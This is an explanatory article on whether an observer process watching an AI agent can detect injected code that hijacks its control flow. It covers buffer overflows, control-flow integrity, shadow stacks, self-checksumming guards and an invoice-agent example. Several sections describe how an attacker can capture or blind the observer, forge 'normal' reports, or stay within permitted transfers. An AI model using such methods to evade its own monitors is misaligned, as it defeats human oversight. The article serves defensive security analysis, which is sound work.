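# Can an AI system's self-monitoring observer detect that injected code has taken over its control flow?

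## What is an observer process, and what does it mean to take over control flow?

An observer process is a program, or part of one, that watches how a computer system runs and raises an alarm when it departs from what its designers intended. Control flow is the order in which the system's steps run. These steps are machine instructions in an ordinary program, and tool calls and hand-offs in an AI agent (a language model connected to software tools so that it can act as well as answer). After a control-flow hijack, an attacker determines which step runs next. One common method is code injection, in which the attacker places their own instructions in the system and gets them to run.

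The observer is also software, and it usually runs on the same machine as the system it watches, so an attacker who can take over the system may be able to take over the observer too. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, already warned that a single hostile user could modify an operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls.

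Kennedy (2008), in *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation*, describes one design for an observer inside an AI system. An "object level" reasons about the outside world and acts in it. A "meta-level" compares a trace, which is a record of the steps the object level has executed, with a model of normal activity. In one implementation, the agent steers a simulated vehicle that collects treasure and avoids ditches. Its program is a set of condition-action rules, and the trace lists the rules that fired recently. The meta-level learns the usual firing patterns while the vehicle runs in a protected environment. Later, it declares a failure only if the pattern departs from the model and the vehicle's situation unexpectedly worsens at the same time. Requiring both presumably reduces false alarms, but an attacker who does no visible harm sets off no alarm.

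### How a processor picks its next instruction

A processor keeps the memory address of its next instruction in a register called the instruction pointer. Normally the pointer advances to the following instruction. A jump instruction puts a different address into it. A call instruction does the same, but first saves the address where the program should resume, called the return address, on the call stack. The call stack is a region of memory that also holds the working variables of each function (a block of code that other code can call). When the function finishes, the processor takes the return address off the stack and resumes there. Programs also store the addresses of functions elsewhere in memory, as function pointers, so that they can select a function while running. Return addresses and function pointers are both code pointers, which are ordinary numbers, mostly in writable memory,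 that determine where execution goes.

Code and data are both bytes, and whether a byte acts as an instruction depends on whether the instruction pointer reaches it. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) gives an example from a Linux machine with an x86 processor, where the five bytes 25 CD 80 00 00 form a harmless arithmetic instruction. A jump to the second byte makes the processor execute CD 80, a request to the operating system that the programmer never wrote, even though the memory is unchanged.

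*Low-Level Software Security by Example* (Erlingsson, Younan and Piessens) describes an attack on a function that joins two strings in a 16-byte buffer without checking their length. Strings of seven and six characters fit. If the second string has sixteen characters instead of six, the result takes 24 bytes, including the zero byte that ends it, and the last eight overwrite what lies just above the buffer on the stack: a saved pointer belonging to the calling function, and then the return address. An attacker who chooses the last three characters correctly can make the return address point back into the string. When the function returns, the processor jumps to that address and executes the attacker's text as machine code.

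The sample payload is only four bytes. It makes one request to the operating system and then jumps to itself forever. Erlingsson and colleagues note that the request could disable security checks, and that the endless loop helps the attacker avoid detection by keeping the program running. An observer that only checks whether the process is still running would find nothing wrong. The Internet worm of 1988 and the Blaster worm of 2003 both overwrote return addresses in this way.

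### New code, old code, and data alone

The attack on the 16-byte buffer is code injection in the strict sense, because the attacker supplies the instructions that run. Hardware can block it by not executing memory that holds data, and x86 processors already had this feature when Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2005.

Attackers responded with code reuse, in which they overwrite a code pointer with the address of code already present in the program or one of its libraries. The best-known variant, "jump-to-libc", is named after the C standard library. The attack adds no new instructions to memory and changes only the order in which existing ones run, so an observer that compares the program's code with a clean copy finds no difference.

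A data-only attack makes legitimate code do the wrong thing by changing the values it uses, without altering any code pointers. Abadi and colleagues concede that their own defence, control-flow integrity (which restricts execution to a map of permitted transfers fixed in advance), would not have prevented the Nimda worm. Nimda exploited software that parsed input strings incorrectly and so launched a command shell when it should not have. The map allowed every transfer along the way. In a doctoral thesis on defences against such attacks, Díez Franco describes exploiting non-control data as one of the techniques attackers turn to now that protections against control-flow hijacking are widespread.

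Whether a data-only attack counts as a hijack depends on the level of description. One could say that it isn't a hijack at the level of machine instructions, since the program followed only paths that its own code allows, but the attacker plainly chose what the system did next. For an observer, it matters which of these levels its trace records. In a Nimda attack, a trace of jumps and calls may look normal, while a trace of launched programs includes a command shell that the web server had no reason to start.

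### An invoice agent and five levels of access

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that handles invoices. The agent loops through three steps. It reads the next message, plans what to do, and acts by calling a tool, such as one that looks up an order or schedules a payment. Each step adds a line to a trace. The observer, a separate process on the same machine, compares the trace with its model of normal runs, in which the agent reads, plans, and acts in that order, and pays only suppliers already on file.

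What this observer can detect depends on what the attacker can write to. Five levels of access are enough for most purposes.

| Attacker access | What the attacker can change | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whatever the system receives from outside | The text of an invoice, or of a web page the agent opens |
| Data memory | Everything the program stores while it runs, including code pointers | The current plan, the supplier list, return addresses |
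| Program code | The program's instructions | The loop itself and any checks built into it |
| The observer | The checking code, the model of normal activity, the alarm | The rule about payments, or whether an alarm goes out |
| The platform beneath | The operating system, firmware and hardware | What either process reads from memory, and whether it runs at all |

An attacker usually ends up with more control than they started with. In the overflow, the attacker first controlled inputs and then gained control of a piece of data memory, which was enough to run new code. A claim about detection is therefore useful only with a stated level of attacker control. Abadi and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker has full control of data memory but cannot modify the program's code, and their guarantee lapses if that assumption fails. Kennedy is concerned that an attacker with access to the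 observer may modify the failure-detection code or prevent parts of the observer from executing.

An attacker can skip levels. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes an operating system of the time that let users request the copying of small amounts of information between their own memory and the system's. The security controls depended on the monitor, the privileged part of the operating system that was supposed to contain users. Because the copying code did not check addresses properly, a user who controlled only the inputs to a request could use it to overwrite part of the monitor with his own code and take over the machine.

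Access to the platform is the worst case, because everything above depends on it. Anderson found that even if a database system's own checks were sound, a "trap door" hidden in the underlying hardware or operating software could suspend them all. He concluded that everyone who designs or maintains that platform would need a security clearance.

### Where control flow lives in an AI system

In the invoice agent, something determines the next step in at least four places.

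The most visible is the text that the model reads and writes, including its tool calls. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) treat this text as control flow in the full sense. They study systems in which several language-model agents share a task, and define the action trace as the list of the agents' actions, where each action's output helps determine the next. A hijack is an adversarial input after which the rest of the trace consists of actions the attacker specified. The attacker controls only inputs, such as a file whose contents look like an error message. In many such systems an orchestrator, itself a language-model agent, chooses the next agent based on status reports from the others. These reports work much like code pointers in a processor, since they are stored content that determines where execution goes.

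The framework, the layer below the text, is an ordinary program that sends text to the model, searches the reply for a tool call, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text for the next round. An attacker who hijacks the framework can run tools without the model calling them. If the framework also writes the trace, the attacker can leave those runs out of it.

The inference software, which loads the model and computes its replies, is also an ordinary program with a stack and function pointers. An attacker who controls it can replace the model's reply with their own, and the framework will carry out any tool call in that reply. The trace will then show a normal sequence of reading, planning and acting.

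The model itself consists of weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and it produces activations, which are intermediate numbers computed for each piece of text. The processor treats both as data, and neither contains addresses to jump to. But they determine which tool call the model outputs, so they play the role in the agent that code plays in a conventional program. An attacker who overwrites some of the weights in memory therefore comes close to rewriting the agent's program, even though this is a data-only attack at the machine level. A check on the inference software's instructions would miss it.

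Input text is also data to the processor that the model may follow as an instruction. Hardware can block the execution of memory marked as data, but no equally firm mechanism separates data from instructions in the text a model reads. Triedman and colleagues call the boundary between trusted and untrusted content in multi-agent systems "blurry", which seems, if anything, to understate the problem.

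### The reference monitor

Anderson wrote for an Air Force that wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write programs on it. The central idea of the report is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as read, write or execute in the cells. The report lays down three requirements:

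- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter it, its verdicts are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

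Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the period, failed to meet these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. But most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, even while working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the whole operating system is counted as the monitor instead, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson thought the success of several penetration exercises was "sufficient comment" on whether the system could resist tampering.

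An observer is weaker than a reference monitor because a reference monitor can block each step before it happens, while an observer that reads a trace may detect a step only afterward. The same requirements mostly still apply, and the invoice agent's observer has trouble meeting them. If the agent's own loop writes the trace, a hijacked loop can omit or invent lines, so the observer no longer sees every step. If both processes run under the same user account, the agent's process probably has permission to alter the observer's files or stop it. Whether the observer is small enough to verify depends on its design. A short list of rules about payments is easy to verify but will miss anything its author did not foresee. A second language model reading the trace might catch more, but it has billions of weights that no one currently knows how to verify. Passing many tests would not prove an observer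 secure either. Anderson said of penetration testing that when a team finds no way in, one can conclude only that the system's security is unknown.

### Before and after the attacker reaches the observer

As long as the observer is intact, detection depends on whether the hijack noticeably changes what the observer records, and does so early enough to matter. Researchers can measure this by staging attacks and counting true and false alarms. In the invoice agent, the observer would detect a payment to an unknown account, but it would miss an inflated payment to a familiar supplier unless the trace also records amounts and the model of normal activity covers them.

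Once the attacker controls the observer, those measurements no longer apply, because the code that produced them may not be the code now running. A captured observer can send an "all clear" identical to a sound observer's. Kennedy points out that a single central observer cannot monitor its own operation independently. Adding another observer to monitor the first does not solve this, because the same problem applies to each observer added. Trustworthy evidence must then come from something the attacker cannot write to.

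An attacker can capture the observer very soon after the hijack. The first instruction in Erlingsson and colleagues' four-byte payload is a request to the operating system, and that request could be the one that turns off the checks. An agent hijacked through text generally acts more slowly because each step waits for the model's reply, so an observer in a separate process may have seconds to raise an alarm. How much of that time it gets depends mostly on whether the agent's process has permission to stop the observer or write to its memory.

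## Can checks built into a program catch a hijack as it happens?

Control-flow integrity (CFI) places the observer inside the program it monitors. A tool adds short checks to the program's machine code, and each check runs just before a jump that an attacker could have redirected. If the control-flow graph, the map of permitted transfers, doesn't include the destination, the program stops without taking the jump. Because it blocks the jump before it happens, CFI is closer to Anderson's reference monitor than to an observer that reads a trace.

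Most jumps need no check because their instructions contain the destination as a constant, which can't change unless someone rewrites the code. Checks are needed for computed jumps, where the program reads the destination from a register or from memory as it runs. The main examples are function returns and calls through function pointers.

### Labels and checks

Abadi and colleagues built their version for Windows programs on x86 processors. An analysis tool builds the control-flow graph from the compiled program, without its source code. The tool usually can't determine which function a pointer will refer to, so it allows every call through a pointer to reach any function whose address the program uses as a value. A rewriting tool inserts a label, a 32-bit number, at each permitted destination of a computed jump. Destinations that the same jumps can reach share a label. Before each computed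 jump, the tool adds a check that the destination's label matches the one the graph requires.

On x86, the label sits inside a prefetch instruction, a hint to the processor to fetch some memory early that has no effect on the program's results. The check takes only a few instructions. It copies the pointer from memory into a register, compares the four label bytes at that address with the expected number, and branches to an error routine if they differ. If they match, the program jumps to the address in the register, because an attacker could change the pointer in memory between the check and the jump. When a check fails, the program aborts at once and reports a security violation through Windows.

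When the program loads, a separate verifier confirms that all the labels and checks are in place. The tools that rewrite the program are complicated and may contain errors, but the verifier would reject the program if they left out a check. Anderson wanted a checker small enough to analyse completely, and in this design people have to trust only a fairly small part.

### A sorting program, before and after tampering

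Abadi and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a function called `sort2`, which sorts two lists of numbers by calling a general function, `sort`, on each. It also passes `sort` a pointer to a comparison function, which is `lt` (less than) for the first list and `gt` (greater than) for the second. Both comparison functions start with label 17. The place in `sort` where execution resumes after a comparison has label 23, and the two places in `sort2` where it resumes after a call to `sort` have label 55.

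In a normal run, `sort2` calls `sort` directly, so that call has no check. `sort` loads the pointer to `lt`, confirms that 17 is at that address, and makes the call. Before returning, `lt` confirms that 23 is at its return address. After sorting the list, `sort` confirms that 55 is at its own return address and returns to `sort2`, which then does the same for the second list.

Suppose an attacker has used an overflow to replace the pointer to `lt` with the address of a library function that launches programs. The check in `sort` looks for 17 at the new address, finds something else and stops the program before the library function starts.

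Two other changes would pass the check because the control-flow graph allows both transfers. If the attacker swaps the pointer to `lt` for a pointer to `gt`, the check finds the expected 17, and the first list comes out in the wrong order. If the attacker changes the return address of the first call to `sort` to point just after the second call, the check finds the expected 55, and `sort2` finishes without sorting the second list. In practice, Abadi and colleagues used a coarser graph than the one in the example.

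Even so, CFI stopped a realistic attack. The researchers wrote a function that finds the median of a list by copying it into a fixed-size buffer and then calling a library sorting routine. An overlong list overwrites the pointer to the comparison function and points it to four bytes in the middle of an existing function. Those bytes move the stack pointer, and the returns that follow run one fragment of existing code after another until the attacker controls the machine. The attack worked on a version of Windows that already blocked the execution of data. With CFI, it fails at the first jump because there is no label in the middle of a function. The researchers also ran a suite of 18 buffer-overflow tests, along with jump-to-libc and pointer attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded.

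### What the proof guarantees

Abadi and colleagues proved their guarantee for a simplified machine whose state consists of code memory, data memory, registers, and a program counter (another name for the instruction pointer). In a normal step, the machine executes the instruction at the program counter. In an attacker step, the attacker replaces all of data memory with anything they like and may change most of the registers, but cannot change the code or the program counter. Attacker steps can happen at any time and as often as the attacker wants.

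Take any run S₀ → S₁ → … → Sₙ that begins at the program's first instruction, with correctly labelled and checked code. The theorem states that for every i from 0 to n − 1, one of two things is true:

- the step from Sᵢ to Sᵢ₊₁ is an attacker step, and the program counter does not move; or
- the program counter in Sᵢ₊₁ is one of the successors that the graph allows for the program counter in Sᵢ.

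So the attacker can rewrite all the data between any two instructions, and execution still never leaves the graph.

The proof is by induction on the length of the run. Roughly, if execution has followed the graph so far, it can't have jumped past the start of a check, so the program has executed the whole check before the jump that follows. The check depends only on code and on a few registers that the attacker can't alter, so the next jump obeys the graph too. Each check therefore relies on the others to stop an attacker from jumping around it. The run starts in a good state and every step preserves that state, so this reliance isn't circular.

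The simplified machine has no threads, virtual memory or dynamic linking (loading libraries while a program runs). Abadi and colleagues did not prove the theorem for x86, partly because nobody had written a complete formal specification of that processor family. For real Windows programs, the evidence is the design and the tests.

### Why the checker can live inside the program

An observer normally needs protection from the program it watches. Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks need little protection because they keep nothing in data memory. The expected label is part of the check's own instructions, the actual label is part of the code at the destination, and the comparison uses registers. This arrangement depends on three assumptions.

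- Labels are unique. A label's bytes must not appear anywhere in the code except in labels and checks. If label 17's bytes happened to occur halfway through some other function, an attacker could point `sort` there and pass the check. With 32-bit numbers, the tool can easily choose labels that don't clash with existing code.
- The program cannot write to its code. Otherwise an attacker could overwrite the check in `sort` with instructions that do nothing. Most systems already enforced this in 2005, except while a program was loading libraries or generating new code.
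- The program cannot execute its data. Otherwise an attacker could write a copy of label 17 into a buffer, put their own instructions after it, and send `sort` there. The check would find exactly what it expected.

If data is executable, random labels that the attacker doesn't know offer some protection, but Abadi and colleagues rejected this option because a lucky, persistent or well-informed attacker would still get through.

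The program must also keep the values that a check uses in registers until the jump, and it must not be able to ask the operating system to make code writable or data executable. *Control-Flow Integrity: Precision, Security, and Performance* (Burow, Carr and colleagues, 2016), a survey of later versions, describes an attack called StackDefiler that exploits a breach of the first requirement. Many later versions rely on the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine code, to insert the checks. When a compiler runs short of registers, it temporarily moves some values to the stack. It doesn't distinguish the values that matter for security, so it may put a value that CFI depends on where the attacker can change it.

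CFI also relies on the platform beneath the program, such as the processor or a hypervisor (software that runs beneath the operating system), to keep the program's code unwritable. This assumption needs particular attention in AI systems because inference software often compiles new code while it runs.

### What the checks cost

On a standard set of benchmark programs, Abadi and colleagues found that CFI made programs take 16% longer on average, ranging from zero to 45%. Program files grew by about 8%. The benchmarks mostly calculate, so a server that spends much of its time waiting for the network would probably slow down less.

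Later versions slow programs less. Burow and colleagues ran several of them on one machine and measured average slowdowns in the low single digits, including 2.3% for Microsoft's Control Flow Guard and 4.4% for a version in the widely used LLVM compiler. According to an earlier survey they cite, industry wants security measures to slow programs by less than 5%. The 2.3% and 4.4% figures aren't fully comparable with the 16%, because both versions check calls and jumps but leave function returns unprotected.

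### Returns and the shadow stack

Labels are a weak check on returns. Many parts of a program may call the same function, and its return must be able to reach all of them, so they share a label. A fixed graph can't record which one made the latest call.

A shadow stack supplies that information by keeping a second copy of the return addresses in memory that ordinary instructions can't write to. In Abadi and colleagues' version, each call saves its return address there as well as on the normal stack, and each return uses the protected copy. Their verifier confirms that no other code touches the protected region. The shadow stack also depends on CFI, because without it an attacker could jump into the middle of an instruction sequence and gain access to the region. Together, the two slowed programs by 21% on average, compared with between 729% and 1,900% for earlier protected shadow stacks.

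With this shadow stack in place, the attack that skipped the second list fails, because `sort` ignores the altered return address and goes back to the right place. But the program never compares the two copies of the address, so it doesn't detect the attack. A designer who wants an alarm has to add that comparison.

Some processors make that comparison in hardware. Intel began selling processors with a built-in shadow stack in 2020, as part of its Control-flow Enforcement Technology, and AMD adopted the feature too, although in 2005 Abadi and colleagues had thought it unrealistic to expect hardware support for CFI soon. On each call, the processor saves the return address to both the ordinary stack and the shadow stack, which ordinary write instructions can't change. On each return, it compares the two copies and raises an exception if they differ. Intel's technology also includes a coarse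 form of labelling, with a single marker for all valid destinations of computed calls and jumps.

Windows supports these shadow stacks, and Linux has supported them since 2023. In January 2025 Linux added support for Guarded Control Stack, the equivalent on Arm processors. A program on a recent machine may still lack the protection, because developers generally have to build the program and its libraries to be compatible, and the system has to turn the feature on.

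### Ten attacks on a browser

In *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software*, Perkins, Kim and colleagues (2009) report a test of built-in checks against human attackers. Their system, ClearView, detects attacks on a running program and then tries to repair the flaw. DARPA, the US defence research agency, hired the firm Sparta to attack it, and eleven Sparta engineers did so at MIT in February 2008. The target was Firefox 1.0.0, an old version of the web browser with many known flaws. The attackers had ClearView's source code, tests and design documents, including its developers' notes on its weaknesses. They prepared ten code-injection exploits and confirmed that each could run code of their choice in an unprotected copy of Firefox.

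ClearView blocked all ten attacks, and the injected code never ran. The main monitor, a commercial product called Memory Firewall, worked inside the Firefox process on each user's machine. It copied blocks of the browser's code into a cache and ran them there. Whenever an instruction tried to jump to code outside the cache, the monitor checked the transfer before adding the next block. A second monitor, Heap Guard, put marker values at the edges of allocated memory blocks and looked for writes to them. Either monitor responded to an attack by shutting Firefox down, so the attacker could still deprive the user of the browser.

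The repair stage was meant to fix that. ClearView had already monitored Firefox during normal runs and recorded rules that always held, such as "this number is never below one". After an attack, a central server sent out patches to check which rules near the point of failure had been broken. It then tried patches that forced those rules to hold. One exploit made Firefox calculate a negative length for a piece of text, which a copying routine treated as an enormous positive number. The length had always been at least one in normal runs, so the patch set it to one, and Firefox survived the attack.

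ClearView repaired seven of the ten flaws during the exercise, each after four to twelve attacks. It could repair two more once the developers changed the settings or gave it more pages to learn from. The last needed a rule about the sum of several lengths, a more complex kind than ClearView could learn. The project's final report, MIT's *Collaborative Learning for Security and Repair in Application Communities* (2011), gives a recovery rate of 83% in its summary, but its detailed results also show seven out of ten, which seems the safer figure.

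The perfect score for blocking is impressive given how much the attackers knew. But all ten exploits tried to run injected code, which Memory Firewall was built to catch. According to MIT, the attackers had a login on the machines, but the exercise's rules barred them from installing a rootkit, a program that hides inside the operating system and controls it. The exercise is therefore little evidence of how the monitor would fare against an attacker who controls the operating system beneath it. The repair score may be somewhat inflated, because ClearView had learned its repair rules from twelve web pages that the developers chose to exercise features with known flaws. The blocking didn't depend on those learned rules.

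### Attacks that stay on the map

The main weakness of CFI is that it raises no alarm when an attacker uses only permitted transfers. A more precise graph permits fewer transfers, but no analysis can make the graph exact for a realistic program. Burow and colleagues give the example of a function that sets a pointer to `foo` in one branch and to `bar` in the other, and immediately calls through the pointer in each. Only one function is possible at each call, but an analysis that goes by the functions' types, or ignores the order of statements, will permit both functions at both calls.

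Developers of CFI often report eliminating more than 99% of possible destinations, but Burow and colleagues note that a 99.9% reduction in a library with 1.8 megabytes of code still leaves 1,841. Researchers have built attacks that use only the remaining destinations. In counterfeit object-oriented programming, the attacker forges data structures that make a C++ program call its own functions in an order the attacker chooses, which is enough for arbitrary computation. Control-flow bending can defeat even an ideal graph, in which every permitted transfer is necessary for the program to work. Such attacks are probably possible whenever there is no shadow stack, and sometimes when there is one.

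Finer graphs of permitted transfers help some programs more than others. One compiler-based version could put all functions in a single group, or sort them by number of arguments or exact type. On a chess program, every setting produced just one group. On the Perl interpreter, the finer settings produced more groups, but the largest was still as big as the typical group under the coarsest setting. A version called πCFI also uses information from the current run, activating a permitted transfer only when the program needs it. This improves precision, although a long run may gradually activate much of the graph.

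Interpreters are a hard case for CFI, which matters for AI agents because developers often write agent frameworks in Python, an interpreted language. The processor runs the interpreter, which handles the agent's loop as data. CFI can confirm that the interpreter's own functions call one another correctly, but the graph has to allow any Python program, so it can't require the agent to read a message before planning or to plan before making a payment. An attacker who altered the invoice agent's loop in the interpreter's memory could make it pay before reading the message, without causing any jump the graph forbids. Checking the order of those steps requires a graph of the agent's own steps.

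Overwritten model weights would also pass every CFI check, as would a false entry in the supplier list. Data-flow checks catch some of these cases by applying the method of CFI to data. An analysis determines in advance which instructions may legitimately have written each value the program reads. The running program records which instruction last wrote to each location and checks that record at each read. For example, the analysis may find that only the supplier-import routine should write to the supplier list. If an overflow in the message reader then changes an account number in the list, the check fails when the payment code reads the number. However, the check passes if an attacker tricks the import routine into adding a false supplier. Data-flow checks tend to add more overhead than CFI checks because programs access memory far more often than they make computed jumps.

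The second phase of the MIT project tried a method with less overhead, monitoring the program's requests to the operating system. For each request to open or delete a file or launch a program, the monitor recorded the details and the chain of function calls that led to it. From normal runs it learned rules, for example that a request made through a particular chain always involves an image file. A Nimda attack would probably break such a rule. MIT reports that this system detected and repaired 92% of attacks of this general kind, with a slowdown of less than 2%.

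It also had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, whereas the attackers in the first exercise had been unable to provoke any false alarms. A loose control-flow graph rarely produces false alarms because it permits too much, but stricter rules can flag legitimate programs. Burow and colleagues had to patch three benchmark programs because the LLVM version of CFI reported violations in their ordinary code. A model learned from normal runs is more prone to false alarms because it treats anything new as suspicious. An observer that has learned which suppliers the invoice agent normally pays will raise an alarm at the first genuine invoice from a new supplier.

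## What can an observer report once the attacker controls it?

Control-flow integrity (CFI) works only while the attacker can't write to the program's code. Suppose the attacker can rewrite the observer itself. In the invoice agent, the observer compares each trace with its model of normal runs and sends the company a one-word report, "normal" or "alarm". Changing one branch is enough to make the observer send "normal" whatever the comparison finds. The rest of the observer may keep working and may even identify the hijack, but the company will still receive "normal".

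The company now gets the same report from a hijacked agent as from an intact one, so it can't use the report to tell them apart.

### What a "normal" report is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how little the company learns. Suppose that the chance of a hijack in any reporting period is 1%. An intact observer raises a false alarm in 2% of periods without a hijack, so it reports "normal" in the other 98%. Suppose also that an attacker who hijacks the agent always captures the observer before its next report, which is then certain to be "normal". The probability of a hijack, given a "normal" report, is

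(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.98) = 0.01 / 0.9802 ≈ 1.02%.

The report raises the probability from 1% to 1.02%, slightly in the wrong direction, because only an intact observer raises false alarms. An attacker could remove even this difference by sending an alarm in 2% of reports.

An attacker who never fakes a false alarm becomes easier to detect over time. If false alarms are independent and occur in about 2% of reports, an intact observer has only about a 13% chance of producing 100 "normal" reports in a row. After such a run, an operator who initially saw a 1% chance that this kind of attacker had controlled the observer throughout should raise that estimate to about 7%.

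The result also depends on how often the attacker reaches the observer in time. The table assumes that an intact observer detects 95% of hijacks and that a captured one always reports "normal".

| Attacker captures the observer before it reports | Probability of a hijack after "normal" | Probability of a hijack after "alarm" |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.05% | 32% |
| In half of hijacks | 0.54% | 19% |
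| In every hijack | 1.02% | 0% |

In the bottom row, an alarm proves that the system is intact, because a captured observer never sends one. The 95% detection rate does not change this. A developer who has measured that rate on an intact observer still needs to know how often the observer sends its report before the attacker captures it.

### Programs that check their own code

One defense is to have the observer check itself for changes. *Self-checksumming* does this with guards, which are short routines spread through a program. *VirtSC* (2019), a paper on protecting software from modification, explains that each guard computes a hash of part of the program's code while the program runs. A hash is a short number calculated from a longer string of bytes, and almost any change to the bytes changes the number. The guard compares the hash with a stored value and, if they differ, triggers a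 response such as shutting the program down. Guards can also check each other's code, so that an attacker who disables one sets off another.

Cohen (1985), in *A Complexity Based Corruption Detection Mechanism*, warned that an attacker could easily bypass guards at the beginning of a program or in any other standard place. He proposed scattering them and writing each one differently, so that finding them all would be very hard. But a guard in a rarely used part of the program may not run until long after the attack.

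A guard also has to assume that the bytes it reads at an address are the bytes the processor executes there. Wurster, Van Oorschot and Somayaji (2004), in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, showed that an attacker can make this assumption false on many modern processors.

Within a year, Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger (2005) responded to the attack in *Strengthening software self-checksumming via self-modifying code*, proposing guards that change their own instructions as they run. Roughly, a program that rewrites an instruction and then executes it can check whether the bytes it writes are the ones that run. Jakobsson (2018), in *Secure Remote Attestation*, accepts that this defeats the attack but points out that malicious software also modifies itself, which makes the technique awkward to use. He proposes a checksum routine large enough to fill one of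 the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used memory), so that substituting other code forces slow reads from main memory, and an outside verifier would notice the delay.

The newest reply, *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (Morse and Kozsik, 2026), combines self-modifying guards with a clock. A guard raises an alarm if its checksum is wrong or if its calculation repeatedly takes too long. On a laptop processor, a guard checked 32.5 kilobytes of code in about 467,000 ticks of the processor's built-in counter. A program that reproduced the calculation without modifying itself took about 42.3 million, roughly 90 times as long, so an attacker who had to run such an imitation would be easy to spot. However, Morse and Kozsik assume that no imitation is fast enough to pass, and their measurements can't rule out a faster one.

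They also proved a guarantee about an abstract model of the scheme and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. If a protected instruction ever runs in modified form, an alarm occurs at some point in the run, though possibly after the damage. The conditions are demanding:

- At least one guard stays unmodified throughout.
- The bytes that the guards read are the bytes that the processor executes.
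- Every clock reading is correct.
- A modification lasts long enough for the next scheduled checks to find it.

Morse and Kozsik list eleven conditions and prove that if any one fails while the rest hold, some attacker can defeat their scheme. So the scheme doesn't protect an observer that the attacker fully controls. An attacker with ordinary user privileges can't falsify the clock if the guards read the processor's counter directly, but one who controls the kernel, the core of the operating system, can. They claim no guarantee against that attacker without an outside clock.

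The guarantee also covers only the checked bytes. If an attacker injects code elsewhere in memory, every checksum still matches. In the invoice agent, the guards could confirm that the observer's instructions are unchanged while the injected code replaces each outgoing report.

### More observers and secret keys

A second observer could check the first, but the attacker may take control of it too. However many observers the company adds, the last one has no observer checking it.

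More observers would still help if capturing one didn't make it easier to capture the others. If an attacker had an independent 50% chance of capturing each of three observers, they would capture all three only one time in eight. But observers on one machine usually rely on the same operating system, so an attacker who controls it can capture them all at once. Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues note in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* that most security products protect themselves with access controls, such as file permissions and the separation between user programs and the kernel. Attackers have been finding ways around such controls for decades.

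Having the last observer in the chain check the first creates a different problem if the programs need updating. Suppose programs A and B each store a checksum of the other. A legitimate update to A changes its checksum, so B must store the new value. That changes B, so A must store a new checksum for B, which changes A again. Cohen noticed that these updates could continue indefinitely. If they stopped quickly, the checksums would be so insensitive that an attacker's changes could probably pass as well. He concluded that if every program can change, at least one must be solely responsible for testing itself. Programs that never change can safely test each other in a loop, which at least forces the attacker to deal with several observers instead of one.

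Another possible repair is to have the observer sign each report with a cryptographic key and have the company reject any report without a valid signature. This stops an outsider from forging reports, but an attacker who controls the observer can read the key if it is in the observer's memory. Moving the key to a separate chip prevents the theft, but if the chip signs anything the observer sends it, the attacker can still get a valid signature on a false report of "normal".

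In Cohen's design, the developer uses a private key to create a program's checksum and then destroys the key. The program stores no secret, only what it needs to verify the checksum, so an attacker who reads all of memory still can't make a valid checksum for a modified program. But the attacker can modify the verification itself, and Cohen conceded that enough corruption can always prevent self-tests from detecting it. He expected corruption on that scale to stop the programs from working, so that users would notice. A careful attacker would keep them working, and the invoice agent would still pay its suppliers on time. Cohen suggested that protecting even a very small part of the system from modification might remove the remaining problems.

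### Cohen's undecidability proof

A year earlier, Cohen (1984) had argued in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that perfect virus detection is impossible. People sometimes take this as the fundamental limit on what a security monitor can do, so the scope of the proof matters.

Here, a virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Suppose a detector, D, can examine the code of any program and always determine correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker writes a program that runs D on its own code, then copies itself into another program only if D returns "not a virus". D is wrong about this program whichever answer it returns, so no such detector can exist.

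Selçuk, Orhan and Batur report in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* that a reader named Steinparz noticed a small gap in the argument. D might itself be a virus, in which case running D spreads an infection and the answer "virus" is correct. Cohen later published a more formal proof, based on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually finishes. Evans gives a simple version in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. He takes any program P, redirects everything it writes to temporary files so that it can't infect anything, and adds an instruction at the end that infects another program. The modified program is a virus exactly when P finishes, so a perfect virus detector could solve Turing's problem.

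David Chess and Steve White went further and showed that there can be a single virus that no program detects without error. As Selçuk and colleagues explain, the virus rewrites itself as it spreads, and one of its variants contains whatever detector the defender has chosen. That variant spreads only if the detector doesn't flag it. Even with a complete sample of the virus, the defender can't write an error-free detector for it.

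An observer can still be useful, because these results rule out only a detector that is right about every program. Evans notes that a detector that answers "virus" every time never misses one. That detector is useless, but security systems commonly use a less extreme version of the same policy and refuse whatever the checker can't approve. The verifier for Abadi and colleagues' CFI rejects any program with a missing check, even if that program would never misbehave. Jakobsson similarly notes that a verifier that checks whether a machine is running known good code doesn't have to recognise every kind of bad code. The invoice agent's observer can hold every payment to an unfamiliar supplier until a person approves it, though this delays payments to genuine ones.

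Cohen was also willing to accept errors. He suggested setting a threshold for events that are rare in normal use and reporting them when they exceed it, although an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it.

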